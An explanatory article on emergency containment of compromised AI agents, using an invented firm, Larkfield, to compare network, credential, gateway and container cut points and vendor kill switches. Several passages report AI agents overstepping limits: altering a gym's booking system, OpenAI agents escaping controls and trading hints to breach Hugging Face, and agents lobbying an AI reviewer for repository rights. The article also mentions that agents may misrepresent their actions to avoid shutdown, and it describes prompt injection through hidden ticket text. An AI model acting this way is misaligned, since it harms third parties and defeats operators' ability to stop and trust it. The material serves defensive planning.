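# "Red button" containment: isolating compromised AI systems in enterprise networks

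## What an emergency containment switch is

In computer security, a red button is an emergency measure that an organisation prepares in advance so that one short action cuts a compromised system off from whatever it could harm. The system may be a laptop, an office network or an artificial intelligence (AI) service, meaning a model or agent that other systems in the company depend on. "Kill switch" is a more common but looser term, which people use for anything from a pause control on a dashboard to the power supply of a data centre.

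Security teams were cutting infected machines off from their networks long before they had to deal with AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as sending email or changing files. An agent that goes wrong can do damage in several places at once, including other firms' systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that strong AI systems can't be shut down by unplugging one computer, because they run across many.

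### What an AI agent connects to

The model inside an agent is usually a large language model, which can only take in text and produce text. The rest of the agent is ordinary software that turns some of that text into actions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a loop in which the agent takes in instructions, fetches any further information it needs, processes the results, may act, and returns a response. The agent may call the model many times along the way, with fresh data each time.

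That loop runs only if five things work: the model, the machine running the agent program, the network, the tools and the credentials. The model may run on the company's own hardware or at a supplier. The agent program's machine is often a rented server, and the network connects it to everything else. Tools are functions the program can call, such as a database search. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that each outside system checks before it lets the agent in. Many are access tokens, which are usually short-lived digital passes that a system presents to use another service.

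The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, adds two complications. Agents have a memory, which can carry bad information from one step to the next, and some can create further agents to handle part of a job.

Larkfield, a company invented for this example, sells appointment-booking software to dental practices. Its AI support agent reads customer support tickets, queries the customer database, emails replies and, when the software is at fault, proposes code changes for a human engineer to accept or reject. The agent runs on a server that Larkfield rents, and it uses an outside supplier's model. Two helper agents run on the same server. One searches the database for the support agent, and the other drafts the code changes. All three agents share five credentials.

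| Credential | What its holder can do | How long it lasts | Where Larkfield cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket token | Read tickets and their attachments | One hour, with automatic renewal | Ticket-system provider |
| Database password | Read customer records | Until someone changes it | Larkfield's own database |
| Email token | Send mail from the support address | One hour, with automatic renewal | Email provider |
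| Code key | Propose changes to the software | Ninety days | Code-hosting provider |
| Model key | Send requests to the model at Larkfield's expense | Until someone cancels it | Model supplier |

One more detail matters later. The model supplier's service fetches ticket attachments directly, so the supplier holds a copy of the ticket token.

Larkfield is careless, but not extremely so. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that keys and tokens are easier to steal when organisations leave them unchanged or share them among agents, and Larkfield does both. The same guidance describes a similar firm whose support-ticket agent relies on an outside scheduling component that nobody reviewed properly. An attacker takes over the component, uses the agent to reach account-management functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

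### Containment among the stages of incident response

Incident response is the work of handling a security breach, from the first warning to restored service. NIST's current guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which practitioners know as SP 800-61 Revision 3. It defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding. Eradication follows where necessary. Staff delete malicious software, disable breached accounts and fix the vulnerabilities that let the attacker in. During recovery, they restore systems, for instance from clean backups, and confirm that everything works normally.

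The previous edition, from 2012, drew these stages as a circle. Preparation led to detection and analysis, then to containment, eradication and recovery, and then to a review that informed the next round of preparation. That suited a time when, according to Nelson and colleagues, incidents were fairly rare and teams usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the 2025 edition spreads the work over six "Functions". Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself, with containment under Respond. Teams apply lessons to all six as they learn them.

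A red button belongs to both sides of that division. Somebody presses it during Respond, but the organization chooses what to cut, builds the mechanism and settles who may use it during the groundwork. Without that preparation, responders would be improvising. Nelson and colleagues also suggest choosing containment measures partly by how long they are meant to last, from an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours to a permanent fix. The red button is at the short end of that range.

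The NIST scheme fits AI agents badly in one respect. Nelson and colleagues give disabling breached accounts as an example of eradication, which happens after the spread has stopped. But an agent gets most of its reach from its credentials. If Larkfield leaves all five credentials working while it investigates, the incident can keep spreading, so cancelling them has to count as containment.

Recovery is worth keeping separate from containment, because the person who presses the button in an emergency should not need to know what the last safe state was. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of an Australian government standard, groups kill switches with rollback and secure decommissioning as means to halt an agent, contain the harm and restore the last known safe state, all of which are sensible goals.

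### What the button sets off

Pressing a red button can isolate a system, shut it down, or revoke its credentials, so "off" is too vague a description. Isolation cuts a system's connections, but the system may keep running. Microsoft says that isolating a device with its product blocks all external connections except those to required security services, and that security staff can manually release the device when it is safe. Shutdown stops the computation and usually erases any evidence in the machine's working memory. Revocation cancels the credentials that let a system act elsewhere. Larkfield could isolate its server while an email token remained valid, or cancel the token while the agent continued to read customer records.

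Commercial terms don't match these distinctions neatly. A "hard stop", as the trade publication TechTarget uses the term, ends network connections, halts the running software and revokes access and keys, all at once. A "session quarantine" suspends one problematic session and leaves the rest running. "Circuit breakers" trip automatically, for example when spending passes a limit. TechTarget reserves "big red button" for a switch that a human operator uses when milder options have run out. Here the term also covers switches that software can trigger with the company's advance permission.

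Legislators have begun to separate these actions too. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), a bill drafted for the US House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain distinct abilities to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut the technology down. The bill also mentions throttling, which slows a system without stopping it.

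A red button differs from action filters and sandboxes, which people sometimes also call kill switches. A filter checks each action an agent attempts and blocks some of them, while the agent stays in service. Larkfield's might block any email that contains more than one customer's details. A red button takes away the agent's ability to act, whatever the action. A sandbox is a closed environment, set up beforehand, where an agent can run without touching anything valuable. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends sandboxes for testing agents before they go into production, and filters once they are there. Both controls work all the time and, if they work well, reduce the need for the button, but neither helps much once an attacker has stolen a password.

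### From the factory floor to Google

The idea of stopping everything with one movement comes from industrial machinery. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1996) defined an emergency stop as a function "to be initiated by a single human action". ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) keeps that wording and also requires that the stop be available at all times, override every other function, and hold until a person deliberately resets it. The reset must not itself start the machine. Each stop device covers a predetermined section of machinery, called its "span of control". The stop does not replace guards and other safeguards.

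Software engineers took up the image for a different kind of emergency. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) lists having a "Big Red Button" as the fourth of eleven lessons from the people who keep Google's services running. The button is a simple, easily triggered action that reverses whatever caused the trouble. Walcer and colleagues write that Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because the engineer who had submitted a dangerous change unplugged a desktop computer before the change could spread. That was luck, so they advise identifying the button before taking the risk. The text is undated but probably from around 2023, since Leng (2023) said in a conference talk, *Ten Things We've Learned From Running Production at Google*, that the discipline was turning twenty that month.

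The factory and Google traditions differ on how much thought should go into pressing the button. ISO wants a stop designed so that nobody has to consider the effects before using it. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in the rollers should not be thinking about the production schedule. Google's engineers drew nearly the opposite lesson from a YouTube outage in 2016, when a risky attempt to shed load set off a cascading failure. They concluded that the riskiness of a remedy should match the severity of the problem. ISO's rule is workable because ISO also requires designers to make sure the stop creates no new hazards. Few companies could promise that about cutting off a network their customers depend on, so for now the red button for AI is closer to Google's approach than to the factory's.

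It also has more forms than either. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, notes that a system can be cut off at many levels, from chips to network connections, and that different incidents will need different switches. Choosing one requires knowing what has gone wrong.

### Four hard cases

For containment purposes, a system is compromised when it acts in ways its owner has not authorised. The cause can be an attacker, stolen credentials or the system's own behaviour. This definition is deliberately broad, and it is useful only if it helps identify the right thing to cut off.

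**A sound model that receives hostile instructions.** A ticket sent to Larkfield might contain hidden text telling the agent to look up other customers and email their details to a stranger. Security people call this prompt injection. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a CV whose hidden text orders a recruitment system to approve the candidate. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that developers can simply patch this weakness, because language models have no built-in separation between data and instructions. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted helper that outsiders can trick into using its powers for their benefit.

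The only fault in the supplier's model here is a weakness that competing models share, so switching suppliers would achieve little. The compromised part is the agent's current run: the text it is working from, anything it has written to memory, and any task it has passed to the helpers. Larkfield needs to stop all three agents, block their email and database tools, and hold the ticket queue so that the restarted agent doesn't read the same ticket again.

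**A sound agent on an infected machine.** In this case, the tickets are harmless but the server is running malicious software. The agent may keep answering customers correctly, but the intruder can read the server's files and memory, which contain the five credentials. Stopping the agent would do little, because the malicious software does not need it. Larkfield has to isolate the server. It also has to revoke all five credentials, because copies of them will work from any other computer. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that a thief who holds an agent's keys can invoke sensitive operations while bypassing the agent's behavioural guardrails. Any filter built into Larkfield's agent would therefore not stop the intruder.

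**A supplier's AI service whose credentials were stolen.** This time an attacker breaks into the model supplier and steals its copy of Larkfield's token for the ticket system. Only the access is compromised; Larkfield's server, agents and model are unaffected. The thief connects directly to the ticket system, which a third firm runs, so neither isolating Larkfield's server nor shutting down the supplier's service would help. Larkfield must cancel the token at the ticket system, along with whatever allows its automatic renewal, and ask the supplier what else was stolen. Nelson and colleagues include a very similar incident among their examples, in which an attacker obtains administrative credentials at a software provider and so puts its customers' data at risk.

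**An agent can exceed its orders with no attacker involved.** In August 2026, an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user altered an Australian gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) relates the episode to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its assigned goal in a way that defeats the goal's intent. OpenAI agents overstepped far more seriously when they escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform.

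Such cases can count as security incidents, not just software faults, because the definition of an incident that Nelson and colleagues use, from a 2014 US law, includes violations of security policies and acceptable-use rules. If Larkfield's support agent starts altering tickets to improve its closure rate, its behaviour is compromised even though nobody has stolen its credentials and the server is healthy. Larkfield must stop the agent and its helpers from acting until someone has changed the goal or the permissions, because a restart alone would probably bring the behaviour back.

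The switch also has to sit outside the agent, where the agent cannot alter it, because a design that depends on the agent's cooperation is a poor one. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown. TechTarget claims that an agent that can ignore a kill command will ignore it, but that is too strong as a general rule.

These diagnoses are much harder to make during a real incident. Strange emails from Larkfield's support address could result from a hostile ticket, an infected server or an overreaching agent. The logs may not show which, because actions taken under a trusted agent's identity look legitimate. The button has to work before anyone knows the cause, so it must stop the agents, isolate the server and revoke the credentials together.

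## Where the cut can be made

Larkfield's button has to stop the agents, isolate their server and revoke their credentials, and the company could do each of these in several places. For example, it could isolate the server through software on the server itself, the surrounding network, or the hosting company's console. Making the cut further from the server requires less knowledge of what went wrong, but it takes down more healthy systems along with the compromised one.

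Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort the options by level, their term for a place where somebody could intervene. Each level has one or more owners, who have technical control of the switch there, and allows both narrow and broad actions. For example, a network engineer can block a single address or disconnect many, and a data centre's operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

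People tend to forget the owner, who may have neither developed nor bought the AI system. Whoever orders a cut therefore needs to know the source of the incident, the least disruptive cut that would stop it, who controls that cut, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Feldgoise and colleagues address policymakers, who might have to find all this out during an incident, but a company can write most of it down beforehand.

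### The machine and the network around it

The narrowest network cut isolates a single machine, and many companies already have the software to make it. Their security software runs a small program on every laptop and server, and that program reports to a central console. When an administrator isolates a machine, the console sends the program a command to make the operating system drop all traffic except traffic to and from the console. Staff can use this remaining connection, called the management channel, to examine the machine remotely, copy evidence from it and eventually release it from isolation. Some products, including Microsoft Defender, can also isolate a machine automatically.

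Isolation leaves programs running, so ransomware can finish encrypting the local disk and an agent can keep changing local files. The cut also relies on software running on the suspect machine, so an intruder with full control of that machine may be able to interfere with it.

A network switch passes traffic between the machines in an office or server room. Disabling a machine's port on the switch has the same effect as unplugging its network cable, and no software on the machine can reverse it. This also cuts off the management channel, so someone has to visit the machine or use a separate maintenance connection. The nearest equivalent for a company that rents its servers is a firewall rule, which it sets in the hosting company's console and the hosting company enforces outside the server.

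Administrators can also isolate a network segment, a group of machines whose traffic to the rest of the network has to pass through a firewall or router. Blocking that traffic cuts off every machine in the segment from the rest of the network, but the machines can still reach one another, so an infection may keep spreading among them.

A company can also block only outbound traffic to the internet and leave its internal network running. This stops most stolen data from leaving and cuts a remote intruder off from the infected machines. It also cuts an agent off from any outside model and from its online tools. It does not protect an internal database from a program on the same network that already has the password. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, recommends permanent controls that keep sensitive data from reaching unapproved destinations. A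 company with such controls can block all outbound traffic by tightening its existing rules, which is much easier than writing new ones during an attack.

### Segmentation decides how narrow the cut can be

Responders can close off a segment only if the network is already segmented. On a flat network, where every machine can reach every other, they can disconnect machines one at a time or disconnect everything. Disconnecting machines one at a time works if only a few are affected and staff know which ones. Early in an incident staff usually don't know, and an intruder can move to a new machine while they work through the list, so their remaining option is to disconnect everything.

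A company that has already divided its network into segments can isolate part of it without shutting down the rest. If the accounts department has its own segment, responders can cut it off while the warehouse keeps working. A segment is comparable to the span of control of a factory emergency stop, which is the set of machines the stop shuts down. The company has to set the segment's boundary before an emergency, because working out which connections each system needs can take weeks.

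The contents of a segment matter more than its size. If the only server that handles staff logins sits among the accounts department's machines, closing that segment locks out the warehouse as well. So the boundaries should reflect which systems have to keep working when others are cut off, and the riskier systems, including AI agents, should have their own segments. Segments also become less isolated over time, as people open paths through the firewall for new projects and forget to close them, and each forgotten path makes the emergency cut a little less reliable.

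Segmentation is also of limited use against agents because it divides only the company's own network. Many of an agent's tools belong to other firms and accept a valid token from anywhere.

### CISA's order of steps

The best-known public instructions for an emergency cut are for ransomware attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the checklist *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!* with the FBI, the National Security Agency and a body that shares threat information among state and local governments. CISA tells victims to take the first three steps in order.

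1. Determine which systems are affected and isolate them immediately. If several systems or subnets (blocks of network addresses, which often match segments) appear affected, take the network offline at the switch. If that isn't immediately possible, unplug the affected devices or remove them from Wi-Fi.
2. Power down devices only if there is no way to disconnect them, because doing so destroys the evidence in their working memory.
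3. Sort the affected systems by how urgently the organisation needs them back.

CISA sets a low threshold for taking the network offline: several systems only have to "appear impacted", because disconnecting machines individually may not be feasible during an incident. Unplugging single devices is the fallback, although it is the narrower measure. This approach makes sense for ransomware, which can spread across a flat network faster than staff can disconnect machines by hand.

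CISA also recommends coordinating the isolation. Intruders may be reading the company's email to learn whether anyone has noticed them, so staff should use phone calls or another separate channel. An intruder who sees the first machine go offline may move to others to keep access, or set off the ransomware everywhere before the network goes down. This is a good reason to prepare one action that makes all the cuts at once. For rented cloud systems, CISA advises taking a snapshot of the disks for later investigation.

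CISA's checklist covers accounts later, under containment and eradication. CISA notes that breaches often involve mass credential theft, and suggests disabling remote-access services, single sign-on (which lets staff use one login for many applications), cloud services and other public-facing systems. Dealing with the network before accounts makes sense for ransomware that spreads from machine to machine. It suits AI agents less well, because revoking their credentials is part of containment and belongs in step one.

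### Accounts, tools and models

Companies usually run a central login system that authenticates users and programs for other applications. Disabling an agent's account there blocks new logins and stops the system from issuing new tokens, although tokens already issued may work for a while longer. It does not affect credentials issued by outside services or individual databases, which somebody has to cancel one by one at the source.

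OpenAI recommends that responders have separate controls for stopping an agent and for revoking its authority. It also recommends revoking the narrowest affected authority, so that useful work can continue. That is only possible if the company has issued narrow credentials, because revoking a shared one cuts off every system that uses it. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials, each valid for one task and one destination, and advises against sharing them.

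Some companies keep the real credentials in a separate program, a credential broker, which issues temporary tokens to agents on demand. Responders can then stop an agent from getting new tokens in one place, at the broker.

Removing a tool is a lighter measure. Agents generally reach tools through connectors, small pieces of software that turn an agent's request into a call to another service. Many connectors follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. If staff remove the email connector, the agent can still read tickets and search the database, so this measure works well when the fault lies in one tool, for instance after a supplier's bad update. OpenAI recommends that companies keep an inventory of approved tools and of the agents allowed to use them, and maintain an emergency path for disabling a risky tool or a whole deployment.

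Removing a connector may not cut off an agent's access to a service, however. An agent that holds the email token and can run commands on its server might call the email provider directly. OpenAI warns that command-line access combined with unrestricted outbound traffic can bypass higher-level controls. Removing the connector therefore reliably cuts off access only when the network blocks the direct route or the agent never holds the credential.

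Blocking the model is more drastic. Many companies send their model traffic through an AI gateway, which IT Brief UK describes as a layer between users or applications and the underlying models. Companies can use the gateway to inspect requests and control access, so it's a natural place for a switch. When an administrator blocks an agent there, its next request to the model fails and the agent cannot choose another step. The block does not recall emails the agent has already sent or stop ordinary code running in the agent program. It also fails if the program can reach a model without going through the gateway, such as the supplier's model over a direct connection or a small model on the same server.

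A block at the gateway disrupts less other work when the gateway can tell its users apart more precisely. Blocking one agent's key affects only that agent, while blocking a supplier stops every employee and program in the company that uses that supplier's models through the gateway.

### Containers and power

Agent programs often run in containers, which package a program with everything it needs and keep it apart from other programs on the same machine. In larger installations, software called an orchestrator starts the containers and replaces any that fail. If an engineer kills an agent's container, the orchestrator may treat this as a fault and start a new copy within seconds. To keep the agent stopped, the engineer has to set the number of copies to zero in the orchestrator.

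Killing a container erases its working memory, which may hold the only full record of what the agent was doing. Pausing it freezes the program and preserves the memory for as long as the machine stays on. Helper agents in other containers keep running unless the command to kill or pause covers them too.

A company can do any of this only if it runs the agent itself. OpenAI's guide distinguishes agents that a company runs on its own infrastructure from agents that a provider runs for it. In the second case, the provider controls the agent program and the machines it runs on, while the customer decides who may use the agent, what data it may see and what authority it has. The customer can't stop the container, so it has to revoke the agent's access and ask the provider to do the rest. Mixed arrangements are common and useful for containment, because the customer can still cut off a connector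 on its own infrastructure when the agent runs elsewhere. OpenAI is itself such a provider, but its guide fairly describes which controls each party has.

Cutting power stops everything on the machine, including malicious software that the security tools can't see and programs unrelated to the compromise. A customer can send a stop command to a rented server through the hosting company's console, but only the hosting company can disconnect the physical machine, and the law may limit who can demand that. CISA's advice to cut power only as a last resort seems right for agents too, since copied credentials would survive the shutdown.

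| Where the cut falls | What stops | What goes on | Who controls it | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, through its security software | All its traffic except the management channel | Programs on the machine | Security team | Anyone who relies on that machine |
| Switch port, or firewall rule for a rented server | All the machine's traffic, unless the rule makes an exception | Programs on the machine | Network team, or the customer through the host's console | The same, plus remote repair |
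| Network segment | Traffic between the segment and everything else | Traffic inside the segment | Network team | Healthy machines in the segment and whatever depends on them |
| All outbound traffic | Data leaving, remote control, calls to outside models and tools | Actions inside the company's network | Network team | Online services for everyone behind the block |
| Account and credentials | New logins and new tokens | The agent program, and for a time the tokens already issued | Login administrators and each outside service | Other programs that share the credentials |
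| Tool or connector | Calls through that connector | Other tools, and direct calls with the same credential | Whoever runs the connector | Other agents that use the tool |
| Model gateway | New decisions by the model | Actions under way, ordinary code, traffic that avoids the gateway | Gateway administrator | Other users of the blocked model |
| Containers | The agent program | Other containers, and jobs already handed to outside services | Whoever runs the agent | Unfinished work and, if killed, evidence in memory |
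| Power | Everything on the machine | Anything already running elsewhere | Owner of the hardware | Every other program on it, and evidence in memory |

Of these cuts, only the one to accounts and credentials affects what a thief can do from another computer. The others act on the agent, its machine or its connections.

### What Larkfield could cut

Suppose that Larkfield's rented network is flat, so the agents' server shares it with the customer database and the booking software that dental practices use all day. An engineer notices strange emails leaving the support address and cannot tell why. She can either shut down the whole network, which would stop dentists from booking patients, or cut off only the agents' server and hope that nothing has spread from it to the database.

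Larkfield could give her better options at little expense by putting the agents on their own segment. The firewall would let their server reach only the database and the four outside services it needs: the ticket system, the email provider, the code host and the model supplier. Closing that segment would stop only Larkfield's automated support, and staff could answer tickets by hand for a day. The firewall would also limit which systems an intruder on the server could reach before the segment was closed.

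With the segment in place, she might first use one firewall rule in the hosting company's console to block all traffic to and from the agents' server, except from a single maintenance address. That would stop the emails, the database searches and the calls to the model. She would then pause the containers of all three agents to preserve their memory for a later investigation. Last, she would revoke the five credentials, which are stored in five different places.

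She may not expect changing the database password to stop appointments, but if the booking software uses the same password as the agents, it will, just as closing the whole network would. The agents need their own database account, and preferably one each, so that Larkfield can disable the search helper without affecting anything else.

Narrower cuts would leave gaps here. Removing the email connector would end the visible symptom, but the email token sits on the same server, where an intruder or a misbehaving agent might use it directly. Cancelling the model key would leave all three agents unable to decide anything, but it would not stop an intruder on the server. Either would be a reasonable choice once she knew the cause, but at ten in the morning she doesn't know it yet.

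Larkfield directly controls only the firewall rule, the containers and the database. Cutting anything else requires a working administrator login at another firm, so the plan should list those logins and a phone number for each firm. A prepared script could make all the cuts together. OpenAI would restrict automated responses of this kind to actions with clear limits that the company has approved beforehand. It wants people to judge serious or ambiguous incidents.

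She also has to check that the cut worked. The simplest way is to try the old email token from a different computer and see whether the provider rejects it. OpenAI recommends running two drills before giving agents much autonomy, one for a compromised tool and another for an attempt to send out sensitive data. A drill would also have revealed the shared database password.

### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

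In the autumn of 2026, two large suppliers launched products that combine some of these cuts. The chipmaker NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September. NVIDIA (2026) calls it a safety enforcement layer that spans software and hardware. The software is OpenShell and the hardware monitor is Sentry.

According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* product page, every agent runs in its own sandbox, and the operating system's kernel limits which files and networks it can reach. Those limits still apply when the agent runs code it has written or starts other programs. A supervisor program outside the sandbox checks each outbound request against the company's rules. For some kinds of traffic, it can let an agent read from a service but block changes through the same interface. A central gateway manages many sandboxes. Another component uses formal logic to check whether a set of rules permits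 anything the operator meant to forbid.

Most of this is permanent control, not an emergency switch, but OpenShell's handling of credentials would change what a switch has to do. The supervisor keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox and inserts them into a request only after checking that the rules allow it. If Larkfield ran its agents this way, the agents would never hold the five credentials, and the company could cut off their use of all five at the supervisor, much faster than by visiting five consoles. This cutoff would not cancel the copy of the ticket token at the model supplier, and an intruder who took over the supervisor would find all five credentials in one place.

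Sentry is closer to a red button. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as governing access requests, monitoring activity and containing threats "from an isolated hardware security layer in milliseconds". It runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. The Ukrainian report InternetUA's *Аварійна кнопка для ШІ* (2026) ("Emergency button for AI") explains that this separation should keep the protection working even after an attacker has compromised the main system. In one of NVIDIA's large data-centre systems, the Vera Rubin POD, the chip sits on the only path between an agent and its model. Closing that path cuts the agent off from the model, as a gateway block does. Software on the main processor doesn't control the closure, which makes it similar to closing a switch port.

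InternetUA points out that NVIDIA's figure of milliseconds is still only a promise. The figure also matters less than it seems to, because it covers only the time needed to act after an alarm, and noticing that an agent has gone wrong may take far longer.

NVIDIA reports that in a test of OpenShell, agents with weakened safeguards spent up to two hours trying to persuade an AI reviewer to grant them rights over a protected code repository, and OpenShell's permission checks stopped them. This is encouraging evidence for the permission system, but NVIDIA ran the test itself, and the test did not involve emergency isolation.

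NVIDIA has also said that its tools could have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, which is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it. According to InternetUA's summary of OpenAI's account, the agents left files containing hints for one another on an internal service for downloading software packages, and reached the internet through flaws in that service. A supervisor that allowed downloads and blocked uploads might well have stopped the agents from sharing hints this way. It is less clear whether it would have stopped them from exploiting flaws in a service they had permission to use, since a hostile request can look like an ordinary download.

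NVIDIA reports that more than 100 organisations, including Microsoft and Anthropic, are working with the platform's technologies. OpenShell's code is open, and other manufacturers can adapt it to their hardware. The Sentry design NVIDIA has presented needs a BlueField-4. A small company like Larkfield could therefore try OpenShell next week, but would get Sentry only if its hosting company had bought the chips. Someone still has to write the rules for either one. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, warns that it is difficult to determine the minimum access an agent needs, because an agent without access to real resources isn't useful.

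### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

CrowdStrike sells the kind of security software that lets administrators use a central console to isolate a laptop. In September 2026, a representative told SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch for rogue agents, at least not in the form customers might expect. SiliconANGLE also reported that month that the company's AI gateway was still in an early test version. On 3 November, CrowdStrike launched a product called AI Kill Switch.

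CrowdStrike's kill switch currently does less than its name suggests. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that an administrator can block an agent's access to its models through CrowdStrike's gateway or another maker's gateway connected to the agent. The model supplier's service keeps running for everyone else. CrowdStrike was still developing wider controls for machines, cloud systems, identities, online applications and browsers. It planned to add the ability to terminate agents on the machines where they run, but gave no date.

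Other coverage was more favorable. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes the launch announcement, which describes terminating an agent where it runs, blocking it from launching again and cutting its network access. *Ügynök-likvidátort rakott a Falcon Guardianbe a CrowdStrike* (2026), from the Hungarian technology site HWSW, lists all three as working features.

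CrowdStrike's technical descriptions support the narrower account. In a blog post the day after the launch, CrowdStrike (2026) promised quick control over access to models and a foundation for coordinated containment later. CrowdStrike's *AI Detection and Response* product page describes cutting off "designated AI models and providers" at the gateway and lists enforcement by type of agent as coming soon. Some of the confusion may come from a separate feature, which lets administrators list the agents that may run on company machines and blocks all others.

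So a buyer in November 2026 was getting only one of the cut points in the table above, the model gateway. If the switch selects by model or supplier, as the product page suggests, pressing it also stops healthy agents that use the same model through the gateway. The planned additions would matter more. *CrowdStrike представила інструмент AI Kill Switch для блокування автономних AI-агентів* (2026), in the Ukrainian trade publication Компьютерное Обозрение, reports that they include revoking access rights in real time, which is the cut most needed for containing agents and one that a gateway can't make.

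The switch also reaches only agents in environments that CrowdStrike's software supervises, as HWSW points out. It can't reach an agent that an employee has set up on a home computer with a company password. It couldn't reach Larkfield's agents either, because they call the model supplier directly. Larkfield would first have to send those calls through a gateway and block the direct route. The switch would then stop all three agents from making decisions, but it would do nothing about malicious software on the server or a stolen ticket token.

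Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the product "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" in comments that Slashdot reproduces from the trade publication CSO Online. It may prevent further actions without undoing earlier ones. Kaushik thinks its effectiveness will depend on how quickly someone detects the problem, which environments the product covers, and whether the attacker has also compromised the security tools. Analysts expect to learn how well it works only after extensive use in live systems. Until then, a company in Larkfield's position would probably gain more from giving its agents their own network segment and passwords.

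## What keeps running after the switch is used

Suppose Larkfield's button takes effect at 10:15. The firewall isolates the agents' server, the containers freeze, and a script cancels credentials. The engineer's screen shows no agents running. At 10:40 a dentist still receives an email from the support address, because an agent had scheduled it with the email provider earlier that morning. The model supplier can also still read tickets, because it holds a copy of the ticket token, which the script missed.

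Residual access is whatever a system can still do after someone uses the switch. Agents tend to have a lot of it, because much of their work and many of their credentials are on other firms' computers. Pressing a button at Larkfield changes nothing on those computers until each firm's systems act on it.

### Tokens that outlive the account

Okta, which sells central login systems, now offers one for AI agents with a feature it calls a kill switch. As of June 2026, Okta described the switch as a manual process in which an administrator disables the agent's record, then the application linked to it, then the authorization server that issues the agent's tokens. After all three steps, the agent can't obtain new tokens, but the tokens it already holds stay valid until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them.

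This switch does not trigger automatically, even when the agent behaves strangely. Okta told customers who wanted a quick response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. It planned to add automatic triggers but had not released any.

In a product announcement, by contrast, Okta said that it could "instantly revoke all access tokens" of an agent that strays from its task. Both descriptions can be true if revocation is a separate action, but an administrator who read only the announcement might well skip it. Agents whose requests pass through Okta's own gateway are an exception. According to Okta's help pages, deactivating such an agent also blocks its unexpired tokens, though it leaves the agent's credentials unchanged.

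An unexpired access token can keep working after an administrator closes the account it belongs to. A common type of token lists its expiry time and its holder's permissions, and carries the login system's digital signature. The service that receives the token checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the login system. This makes each request fast, but the service can't tell that the account has been closed.

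*Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on Insinuator, the blog of the security company ERNW, reports that in Entra ID, Microsoft's login system, an access token that an attacker already holds can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens. Refresh tokens are longer-lived credentials that a program exchanges for new access tokens. Revoking them is still essential, because otherwise the attacker can renew the access token indefinitely. Larkfield's ticket and email tokens renew themselves in this way.

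Services could instead check every token they receive with the login system. Entra ID doesn't offer this because Microsoft considers an extra check on every request too much overhead. Microsoft also tried shortening token lifetimes, but found that this made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

### Continuous access evaluation

Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation, which rechecks permission during a session. When an administrator disables an account, changes its password or revokes its refresh tokens, Entra ID notifies participating services, which then refuse the account's tokens, even unexpired ones. A service can also tell Entra ID when a token is used from an unexpected network address.

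Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns that notices can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Rules about network addresses take effect at once. Changes to group membership or access policies can take up to a day, although Microsoft has cut the delay to two hours for some policy updates. An account removed from a privileged group may therefore keep its privileges until the next day unless the administrator also revokes its sessions. People who are already editing a shared document may keep access until they close it, and instant enforcement does not cover guest accounts.

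ERNW's testers triggered each type of event and then tried a token every ten seconds until the service rejected it. SharePoint and Teams usually rejected it within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator had explicitly revoked the tokens. Microsoft Graph, an interface that programs use to access much of a company's Microsoft data, took from a few seconds to several minutes. The testers measured each combination only three times, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that Microsoft's 15-minute limit is cautious.

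Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Insinuator reports that only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens the testers could inspect supported the mechanism. Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys, showed no sign of supporting it. Even when a service does support it, the program requesting a token has to ask for the revocable kind, so a thief with a stolen refresh token may be able to ask for an ordinary one instead.

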